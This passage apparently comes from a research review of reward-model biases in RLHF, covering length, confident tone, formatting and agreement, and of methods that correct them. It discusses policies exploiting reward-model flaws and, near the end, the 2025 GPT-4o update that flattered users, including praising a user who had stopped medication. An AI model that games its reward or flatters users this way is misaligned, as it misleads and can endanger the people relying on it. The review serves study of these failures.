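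A KL penalty prevented the late decline but also made the improvement smaller. This fits the view that limiting optimization protects users from exploits that nobody has patched.

### Penalties without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy still has an implicit reward for each answer, equal to β times the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to give that answer than the starting model was. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park and colleagues added a length term to this training. At the ideal optimum, this is equivalent to subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each token.

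Lamparth and colleagues reexamined the published figures. Answers did become shorter, but length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variation in implicit reward on the trained policies' own answers in 11 of the 12 penalized settings. In ordinary DPO, implicit reward is only weakly linked to length on the training comparisons but much more strongly on the policy's own answers. A developer who measured the link only on the training data would underestimate it.

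Shortening the answers did not reliably improve them. In summarizing Reddit posts, with β at 0.05, two penalty strengths lowered the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from about 56 percent to about 45 and 44 percent. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each setting was trained only once, so neither calculation includes variation between runs. On a dialogue dataset, and at other values of β, the changes were within the noise. Nobody measured confidence or other untargeted features in these policies, so the lower win rate could reflect displacement, overcorrection or a bias in the judge toward longer summaries.

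### Multiplying the score instead of subtracting from it

The most encouraging results come from a method that Li and colleagues call group relative reward rescaling. They argue that subtracting a penalty gives the policy a shortcut, since it can earn points for brevity whether or not the answer is any good. In their tests of subtracted penalties, rapid shortening took over at every strength they tried and the task reward fell. Their method instead multiplies the score by a factor that depends on length:

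new score = score × 1 / (1 + α × length / group average)

With α at the chosen value of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps about 75 percent of its score, and one half as long keeps about 86 percent. The shorter length therefore adds about 0.10 points for an answer that scores 0.9 before the penalty, but only 0.03 for one that scores 0.3. If the penalty were subtracted instead, both answers would gain the same number of points.

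Dividing by the group's spread undoes some of this when all the answers score alike, because they then differ only in length. Li and colleagues drop groups in which every answer gets the top score. They also choose α so that a top-scoring answer of average length almost never falls below its group's mean, which keeps the penalty from discouraging typical good answers.

They trained two Qwen3 chat models with the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. The table shows results for the larger one, which has 8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks where a language model judges the answers.

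| Training | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of the answers. Rescaling prevented nearly all of that growth and produced slightly higher scores. Under ordinary training, the 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. With rescaling, its score rose to 44.1, at 859 tokens. In these runs, the policy evidently had better ways to earn reward than padding, and it learned them once padding no longer increased its reward.

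This counts against the idea that length control must make a model worse. It also supports the view that the trivia loss was an overcorrection, since the penalty here removed a lot of padding and left answers at about their starting length. But the comparison can't settle the question because the two experiments differ in too many ways, including the policy, the prompts, the length cap and the form of the penalty.

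The main results for these chat models are benchmark scores and token counts. They don't measure verbalized confidence, sycophancy or factual accuracy, so they can't show whether exploitation was fully removed or some of it shifted to other forms while the models improved. Rescaling doesn't correct the reward model's other errors. If the reward model overrates a confident answer, that answer also gets a larger bonus for being brief, and a judge with the same bias would score it higher too.

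## Reward models corrected to ignore length

A length penalty offsets a reward model's bias but leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also correct the reward model so that its scores depend less on length, then use the corrected scores to train a language model or select answers. The correction can change the reward model's training data, architecture, final scores or internal activations. All of these methods weaken the measured link between score and length. However, even if the link weakens on the data a developer checks, it may persist or even reverse among the answers compared with each other during training.

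### How the corrections work

The simplest correction is to balance the training data so that longer answers win as often as shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues found that this could push a reward model's accuracy almost down to chance. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) grouped comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens, and balanced each group. For example, if the longer answer wins 600 of the 1,000 comparisons with a difference of 20 to 30 tokens, discarding 200 of those wins leaves 400 wins and 400 losses.

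Balancing the data works like a length penalty. It lowers the odds in favor of the longer answer from 3:2 to 1:1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits the balanced data perfectly will therefore reduce the longer answer's lead by ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points, even if the longer answers won because they contained more information.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the architecture instead. ODIN has two scoring outputs, called heads, one for quality and one for length, and they share the rest of the network. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict the annotators' choices. Training also minimizes an extra term:

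|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This term reaches its lowest value, −1, when length has no correlation with the quality score and a perfect correlation with the length score. The length head should then capture the part of annotators' preferences that was due to length. Developers discard the length head after training and use only the quality score to train the policy.

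Chen and colleagues report that ODIN removed almost all of the reward's correlation with length. They trained many policies with different settings and compared those with answers of similar length, so that long answers would not have an unfair advantage. At a given length, a language-model judge rated the ODIN policies higher than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. This held for two reinforcement learning algorithms, even when the ordinary runs also used length penalties and capped rewards and had more compute for tuning.

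A third method needs no retraining. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, 2024) treat each score as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus at a given length, they fit a line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the most weight to the closest answers and the least to outliers. They repeat this across all lengths to get a smooth curve, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

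The correction raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training data for direct preference optimization. This improved the length-controlled win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers after a statistical correction for length, in all four combinations of language model and reward model they tested.

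The method assumes that true quality is, on average, the same at every length. Hu and colleagues found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, which suggests that this assumption is often false. In such cases the curve partly reflects real differences in quality, and the correction removes those too.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted the curve of reward against length during training. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The two models then take turns training, switching every eight steps. The reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The small network learns whatever relationship remains between the scores and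 length.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases dipping slightly. A fixed penalty per token can't match that shape, because a penalty large enough to cancel the early rise also subtracts points that longer answers never gained.

Zhao and colleagues tested the result by having reward models pick the best of eight answers. FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate against the starting model from 68.3 to 72.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.9 to 66.7 percent for Gemma2-9B. The reward models' accuracy in predicting annotators' choices changed by less than one percentage point.

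The last method works on the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues took pairs of correct answers to the same math problem, one concise and one wordy. They averaged the final-layer activations for each group and subtracted the concise average from the wordy one. The difference gives a direction, p, that represents wordiness. They scaled p to length 1 and removed it from the activations for each new answer:

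corrected activations = activations − (activations · p) p

The reward model then computes its score from what is left. In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, so this projection also amounts to subtracting a penalty. The penalty depends on how far the activations extend along the wordiness direction, not on the number of tokens.

Fein and colleagues tested the projection on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. For an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across five reward models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. They call this no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

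### Why two tests of ODIN disagree

Bu and colleagues built their own version of ODIN to compare with their methods, and so did Zhao and colleagues. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with annotators' choices. Bu and colleagues trained their reward models on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, and used the other two datasets only for testing. Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on rm-static, a set of dialogue comparisons.

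| Test by | Base model | Test data | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | WebGPT | 62.2% | 57.9% |
| Bu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Stack (technical questions) | 60.7% | 54.4% |
| Bu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | rm-static | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | rm-static | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma2-9B | rm-static | 66.4% | 67.8% |

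Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of data. On rm-static, both teams found that ODIN had little effect on accuracy or slightly improved it. The base model seems to matter less, because Bu and colleagues also saw accuracy fall by more than four points with Llama-3-8B and with Vicuna-13B. In their tests, ODIN preserved accuracy best on rm-static, where it also left the most length bias, with a correlation of 0.23 between score and length, compared with −0.07 on WebGPT and 0.10 on Stack.

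Bu and colleagues attribute the losses on WebGPT to overcorrection. ODIN raised the reward model's error rate from 19 to 45 percent where annotators had chosen the longer answer, and lowered it from 64 to 39 percent where they had chosen the shorter one. Any reward model that relies less on length will tend to lose accuracy in the first group and gain it in the second, because a rule that always picks the longer answer is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second.

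Even a drop in overall accuracy is hard to interpret. In Zhao and colleagues' test data, annotators chose the longer answer in 58 percent of comparisons, so a reward model that relies on length scores higher even if annotators were wrong to favor longer answers. Policies trained with the corrected reward models are better evidence, but the two teams also tested those differently.

Bu and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o compare each one with a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. ODIN shortened the mean answer from 261 tokens to 206, and its answers won 28 percent of comparisons, lost 31 percent and tied the rest. The researchers did not adjust these verdicts for length, so a slight preference for long answers in the judge could explain the difference. Balancing the data did more damage, cutting the mean answer to 125 tokens, well below the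 starting model's 198. That policy won only 25 percent of comparisons and lost 45 percent.

Zhao and colleagues did adjust for length. With best-of-eight selection, ODIN raised the win rate by 3.1 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Gemma. With direct preference optimization, the gain was only about half a point for either model. ODIN's effect on policies was small in both studies, and whether it was positive or negative depended partly on how the researchers measured it.

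To avoid overcorrection, Bu and colleagues added a third head, which reads only the prompt and sets how much the length score counts. On WebGPT, accuracy rose to 63.2 percent, slightly above the uncorrected model's. The resulting policy averaged 228 tokens per answer, and it won 37 percent of comparisons against the uncorrected policy and lost 28 percent. With the other two base models, however, accuracy was slightly lower than without correction. The results give some support to the idea that some requests need longer answers, in which case removing all credit for length is a mistake.

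### A correlation that nearly disappeared and also grew

Lamparth and colleagues tested the fitted curve and the projection on a harder task. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Five reward models then each picked the answer with the highest score, with and without a correction fitted on other prompts.

The researchers measured the correlation between score and length in two ways. The pooled correlation treats the answers to all prompts as one set, while the within-prompt correlation is calculated for each prompt separately and then averaged. Across the five reward models, the fitted curve cut the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

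A made-up example shows how both can happen. A reward model scores two answers to a factual question and two answers to a request for an essay. The example uses a straight line in place of the fitted curve, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.8 points per hundred tokens. The correction therefore subtracts 0.8 points for every hundred tokens above the average length of 250 and adds 0.8 points for every hundred below it.

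| Prompt | Answer length (tokens) | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Factual question | 200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Essay | 300 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Essay | 400 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Before the correction, the pooled correlation between length and score is 0.89, although length makes no difference between two answers to the same prompt. Afterward, the pooled correlation is exactly zero, but the shorter answer to each prompt scores 0.8 points higher. This happens because the essays scored higher for some reason other than length, and the correction line wrongly included their lead as an effect of length.

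Only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect training or selection. Adding the same number of points to all of a prompt's answers changes neither the best-of-N choice nor the best policy under a KL penalty. A developer could avoid the mistake by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the line. In the example, the slope would then be zero and the scores would not change.

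Balancing avoids this problem because each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. ODIN and FiMi-RM may share the fitted curve's weakness, because both measure correlation across a training batch, which normally mixes prompts. Lamparth and colleagues did not test them.

The table gives the AlpacaEval results for each reward model. A positive correlation means longer answers to the same prompt tended to score higher. The length-controlled win rates compare answers picked after correction with those picked before it, so 50 percent means no change.

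| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, fitted curve | Correlation, projection | Win rate, fitted curve | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
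| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Correcting with the fitted curve made all three Skywork models switch from slightly favoring longer answers to slightly favoring shorter ones. The correction worked better on DeBERTa, which had the strongest length bias of the five models. Huang and colleagues also found that their method helps strongly biased reward models the most. The developers of the other four models had already tried to remove length bias from the training data, so those models had less bias to correct.

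On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the fitted curve had the opposite effect. All five reward models ended up favoring longer answers to the same problem, and the average size of the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.076 to 0.096. This may be because harder problems lead to longer solutions and lower scores, in which case the pooled curve would slope downward and subtracting it would add a reward for length. With the AllenAI model, the share of selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

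These effects are mostly small. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about one percent of the variation in scores, and the fitted curve's win rates are all within two points of 50 percent. The length-controlled win rate also isn't fully independent of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent depending only on how long a response it was told to write.

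The projection did better, with gains on four of the five reward models. It also brought all five within-prompt correlations closer to zero. A likely reason is that the researchers computed its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts could not distort it. On GSM8K, the projection raised accuracy with DeBERTa from 32.8 to 36.4 percent and changed accuracy with the other four models by at most 0.2 points.

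The AllenAI model is the exception. The projection removed most of its small bias against length, leaving the within-prompt correlation between reward and length near zero, but the answers the corrected model picked won only 46.2 percent of comparisons. The removed direction may have carried useful information along with length, or the judge may have favored the shorter answers that the uncorrected model picked.

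The comparison also needs an independent repeat. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so the projection's developers ran the test in which it beat the fitted curve. They used the fitted curve with its original settings, without tuning it for each reward model. For AlpacaEval they computed a new wordiness direction from AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from math problems, so the result doesn't show that one direction works for every kind of request.

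### Reward models that prefer a short wrong answer

Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalize long answers even when they are right. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct answers to be longer, with an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the longer version.

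The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but it picked the correct answer much more often when that answer was wordy. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy, so they could prefer a concise wrong answer.

Fein and colleagues blame the data that developers curated to remove the preference for long answers. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same reward model trained with and without the curation. The newer models also differ from DeBERTa in size, architecture and many other ways.

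The reversal isn't general either. Skywork Llama 8B, one of the models that penalized wordy math answers, tended to score longer answers to the same prompt higher on AlpacaEval (correlation +0.134). Li and colleagues' policy also doubled the length of its answers under this reward model. The same reward model can therefore score long answers too low in math and too high on open-ended requests. A stronger or weaker uniform correction would fix one problem and worsen the other, which supports Bu and colleagues' case for adjusting the correction to the prompt.

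The reversal looks like overcorrection rather than displacement. Length still causes the errors, but its effect on the score has changed sign. If this were displacement, the errors would remain after a developer set the reward for length correctly. Fein and colleagues came close to testing this by removing the wordiness direction. The gap between concise and wordy answers shrank while accuracy on the concise ones held steady, so most of the fault must have been along that direction. But the direction came from rewritten answers, so it may also include changes in repetition or tone that the rewriting introduced.

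Lamparth and colleagues also read the reversal as overcorrection. They add that displacement would fit the published figures too if another, unmeasured feature had changed. Even a pure overcorrection gives a policy a new way to exploit the reward model, because leaving out steps that a reader needs can now raise the score.

None of these tests shows whether correcting for length increases other exploits, because the researchers measured length, accuracy and judges' preferences, but not whether the selected answers sounded more confident or flattered the user more. The best-of-64 experiment is well suited to testing this. It keeps the distance from the starting model fixed, so when selection rewards length less, other rewarded features should tend to increase. The projection's higher win rates suggest that quality was one of those features. Confidence could be another, since Fein and colleagues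 found that the same reward models score direct answers higher than hedged ones. Researchers could check this without new training by comparing how confident the answers sound when selected with and without the correction.

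## Confident tone, formatting and familiar style in corrected reward models

Four of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from developers who had already tried to remove length bias from the training data. These models still have other faults, including a strong preference for confident wording. But those faults may have existed before the patch, and few studies compare the same reward model before and after patching.

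### The cost of admitting doubt

Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from four test sets covering math, general knowledge and reasoning. They wrote each answer twice, once directly and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model would rank the direct right answer first, the hedged right answer second, the hedged wrong answer third and the direct wrong answer last. The wrong answers are ranked this way because a hedged mistake does less harm than a direct one.

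The table gives averages over the four test sets, before and after a correction for hedging. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy a reward model lost when the right answer was the hedged one.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat direct wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy lost to hedging, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
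| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 | −1.5 |

Before the correction, all five reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was not hedged. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On the math questions, Skywork Llama 8B, then the leader on RewardBench 2, scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one almost three-quarters of the time.

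The newer models penalize hedging more than DeBERTa, the only one of the five without a correction for length. Displacement would produce this difference, but DeBERTa's low accuracy is a simpler explanation. It was close to chance on these questions even without hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose, and a weak model's scores may respond less to any change in wording.

For the correction, the researchers used the same kind of projection as they had for length, this time along the direction that separates hedged from direct answers. It recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and left the average RewardBench 2 score at 70.1 percent. It also affected text without the stock phrase. In 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where the correction changed the winner, GPT-5.1 rated the new winners 3.3 out of 10 for uncertainty, compared with 2.4 for the old ones.

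The correction may go too far in some cases. Before the correction, Skywork Llama 8B always scored the direct version of the right answer higher than the hedged one on math questions it ranked correctly. After it, the model did so only 60 percent of the time, and 51 percent on questions it ranked incorrectly. A policy trained on those scores could learn to hedge unnecessarily. On PlausibleQA, another test set, the figures were 74 and 23 percent, so the corrected model scored hedged answers higher mainly where its ranking was wrong.

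In another test, the researchers appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each right answer and noted which version scored highest. A reward model should prefer high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the rest. Before correction, the correlation between the confidence a model preferred and its ability to answer ranged from 0 to 0.35. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. Applying the correction at half strength did not harm Skywork Llama 8B. Confidence, like length, partly reflects quality, so removing its entire effect on the reward can discard useful information.

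### Annotators also trust an assertive tone

The preference for confidence probably starts with people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either assertive or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the unsure texts than in texts written without special instructions, although the researchers' own count was lower.

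Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Some of that correlation may arise because good answers sound more assertive, rather than because an assertive tone raises quality ratings. But factual errors also lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. A reward model that predicts such ratings accurately will tend to reward an assertive tone, even if its training data is balanced for length.

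In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a confidence score to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. Both reward models in their main test consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad.

The researchers then trained policies from two language models with no earlier preference training. Ordinary reinforcement learning generally made the policies more accurate but less well calibrated, even though the training prompts contained no request for a confidence score.

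They tried two patches. One trains the reward model further on answers with random confidence scores, teaching it to prefer high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

new score = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here "score" is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. A policy that states 90 percent confidence gains 0.8 points if its answer scores one point above the running average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. The formula uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, so a policy can still gain reward by stating high confidence in an answer that the reward model overrates.

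Both patches lowered calibration error compared with ordinary training and kept accuracy about the same or better. With Llama 3 on grade-school math, the first patch reduced calibration error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7. The policies also performed about as well as before on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation. A patch aimed specifically at overconfidence can therefore reduce it.

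### Formatting before and after a patch

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the few before-and-after comparisons. It tests the reward model FsfairX and OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to counter several biases, but not formatting bias. Both models judged pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, with 200 pairs per feature. The table shows how often the answer with the feature won, so 50 percent means no preference.

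| Feature | FsfairX (before) | OffsetBias (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84% |
| Emojis | 15% | 28% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

The preference for lists grew by 15.5 points, too much to be chance with 200 pairs. A mild preference for an affirmative tone became a stronger bias against it. But the biases on bold text, emojis and exclamation marks all moved closer to neutral, and the one on links barely changed. The patch seems to have helped overall. In a separate test of whether style can outweigh correctness, OffsetBias got 50.2 percent of the hardest pairs right, compared with 43.3 percent for FsfairX.

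The growth in list bias may have been an accident of the new training data, even though it looks like displacement. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons without any lists, and it was almost neutral, choosing the list 51 percent of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list won, making up only 0.7 percent of the data, the rate rose to 77.5 percent. If the winning answers in a patch's data happen to contain more lists than the losing ones, the patch will teach a preference for lists, whatever it does to other biases.

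Direct correction also reduces formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN's two-headed design, giving the reward model one output for quality and one for formatting. The preference for bold text fell from 89 to 50.5 percent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 percent, while accuracy on RewardBench changed little or improved. Deleting every comparison that contained either feature removed the bias just as well, but it discarded 57 percent of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

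### Style against correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe that separate test in *RM-Bench*. They prepared a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,327 prompts, with each answer in three styles: brief, detailed, and detailed with Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. In one example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

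In easy pairs, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in hard pairs the wrong answer does. The best of nearly 40 reward models got 89.0 percent of easy pairs right but only 46.6 percent of hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. But one model based on SOLAR, an open language model, did better on hard pairs (69.4 percent) than on easy ones (57.5 percent).

Developers have since made a lot of progress on this test. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) has a table of scores for Skywork's second generation of reward models, including the three that Fein and colleagues tested. It also shows how much accuracy each model lost to hedging.

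| Reward model | Easy pairs | Same style | Hard pairs | Points lost to hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B, first generation | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | not tested |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B, second generation | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, second generation | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 23.1 |
| Skywork Llama 8B, second generation | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 27.1 |

The newer Llama model is far better at choosing a plain right answer over an elaborate wrong one, but it still loses 27 points when the right answer includes a hedge. Resistance to one kind of style evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Fein and colleagues didn't test the first generation, so these figures don't show whether its penalty for hedging was larger or smaller.

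Public rankings of language models face the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In August 2024 its operators introduced style control, which estimates how much length and Markdown formatting affect the votes and adjusts the rankings to account for that effect. Liu and colleagues took their style features from this method.

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models using reward models rather than users' votes, first with an ordinary reward model and then with one corrected for bold text and lists. The correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up two places to first and Llama 3 70B down three places to fifth. Such a correction removes the advantage only from the features it counts. If voters trust an assertive tone as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, adjusting for length and Markdown still leaves developers a reason to make their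 models sound confident.

### Answer order and familiar style

Fein and colleagues also found that the order of the options in a question affected the scores. In one test, they listed four options in a sentence and moved the right one from first place to last. This changed Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy by 24 points on math questions but made no difference on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the four newer models generally favored the first. A policy can't rearrange a user's question, so it could exploit this bias only by learning to choose options from certain positions.

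A policy can more easily exploit a preference for a particular model's style. To measure this preference, the researchers calculated how probable an answer was under each of ten language models, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A high score means the text is unusually typical of that model. Across 4,800 answers, these scores had an average absolute correlation of only about 0.1 with the reward. The strongest correlation, 0.37, was between the rewards from Skywork Qwen 0.6B and how typical the text was of Qwen2.5-7B.

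Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models favor styles that were common in their training data. That may be true, but text typical of Qwen2.5-7B had the highest correlation with reward in all five reward models, so that text may score well because it is better. The reward models also did not consistently favor text typical of their own base models, and Skywork Qwen 0.6B scored such text slightly lower.

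### Why agreement resists the same correction

Removing a single direction worked well for hedging and for the clearest length biases, but less consistently for answer order. On multiple-choice math questions, it cut the variation in DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but it had no effect on Skywork Llama 8B.

Removing a direction failed to fix sycophancy. The test included a suggested answer in the user's message. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, it sided with a wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 percent of the time. The researchers then removed the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On BigBench, this reduced how often Skywork Qwen 8B followed wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16 percent. But it also reduced how often the model followed right suggestions on questions it would otherwise have missed, from 57 to 16.8 percent.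 On the math questions, the AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions more often and right ones less often.

A second experiment helps explain the difference. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the reward model's activations to distinguish two kinds of text, removed the direction it had used, and trained another. For hedged and direct answers, the first classifier had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1, while the second was near chance, at 0.52 to 0.56, so a single direction held nearly all the information about that distinction. For harmful and helpful agreement, even the first classifier's AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.77. The reward models represent the two kinds of agreement in much the same way, so a correction that removes one also removes the other. Writing style was easier to detect than harmful agreement, but Fein and colleagues class it with sycophancy because style is entangled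 with the content of an answer.

Removing one direction can also change the reward for another feature. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w. Let d be the change in activations that a hedge causes, and p the length direction. Before the length correction, the hedge changes the score by w · d. Afterward, it changes the score by

w · d − (w · p)(p · d)

Suppose adding a hedge lowers an answer's score by 2 points overall and moves the answer half a unit along the length direction, where each unit earns 1 point. Removing the length direction then raises the penalty for hedging to 2.5 points, because the reward for length had been offsetting part of it. If the reward model instead deducts 1 point per unit of length, the same correction lowers the penalty to 1.5 points. Correcting for length could therefore strengthen the preference for confidence in an older reward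 model and weaken it in one that developers have already overcorrected. Fein and colleagues don't test this, because they compare each bias before and after its own correction.

### Searching for biases without a list

All these tests depend on someone suspecting the bias first. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model describe possible biases and refine the descriptions over repeated rounds. They found that Skywork's second-generation 8B reward model often scored answers with redundant spacing or invented content above better answers.

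Strong reward models still have many faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found the Llama version of the same Skywork series highly susceptible to several kinds of bias. But finding faults helps developers correct them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible exploits from 50 pairs of answers scored by an older reward model. Training on examples that countered such exploits improved three reward models on two tests of bias, with little loss of general ability.

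An audit of a single version can't show whether an earlier patch strengthened any of these biases. For instance, invented details may have earned extra reward before anyone corrected for length.

### From a biased reward model to a biased policy

A bias in a reward model affects training only if the policy produces answers that differ in the relevant feature and other differences in score don't outweigh the bias. There is some evidence that biases carry over to the policy. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different data. Those that did better on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs produced policies whose scores depended less on length and formatting. Across math, code and safety tasks, the correlation between reward-model and policy performance was 0.55, which is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

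The training runs by Lamparth and colleagues are a counterexample. They used Skywork Llama 8B, which has a 27-point penalty for hedging, yet without a length penalty the policy's verbalized confidence did not rise. This may be because their starting model, unlike those of Leng and colleagues, had already been through preference training and so had less room to become more confident. The measure may also have missed a change in tone. *BiasReducer* (2026) checks for such a change more directly, using a judge prompt to flag answers that assert more than their evidence supports.

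A nearly neutral reward model can still produce a biased policy. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimization, using the reward model that chose the version with lists in 51 percent of test pairs and the version with bold text in 57.5 percent. The resulting policy used more bold text and lists than before. The versions in each test pair differed only in formatting, so the test could not detect a reward for something that usually accompanies formatting. If the better answers in training also tended to contain lists, the policy could have learned to use more lists without any direct reward for them.

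## Flattery in ChatGPT and training against agreement

Fein and colleagues could remove a reward model's preference for confident wording, but not its tendency to side with the user. That tendency caused one of the best-known failures of a preference-trained chatbot. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised everything they wrote. When Goldman asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes more serious cases. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking up.

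### How the update came to reward flattery

OpenAI first explained the flattery in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025.

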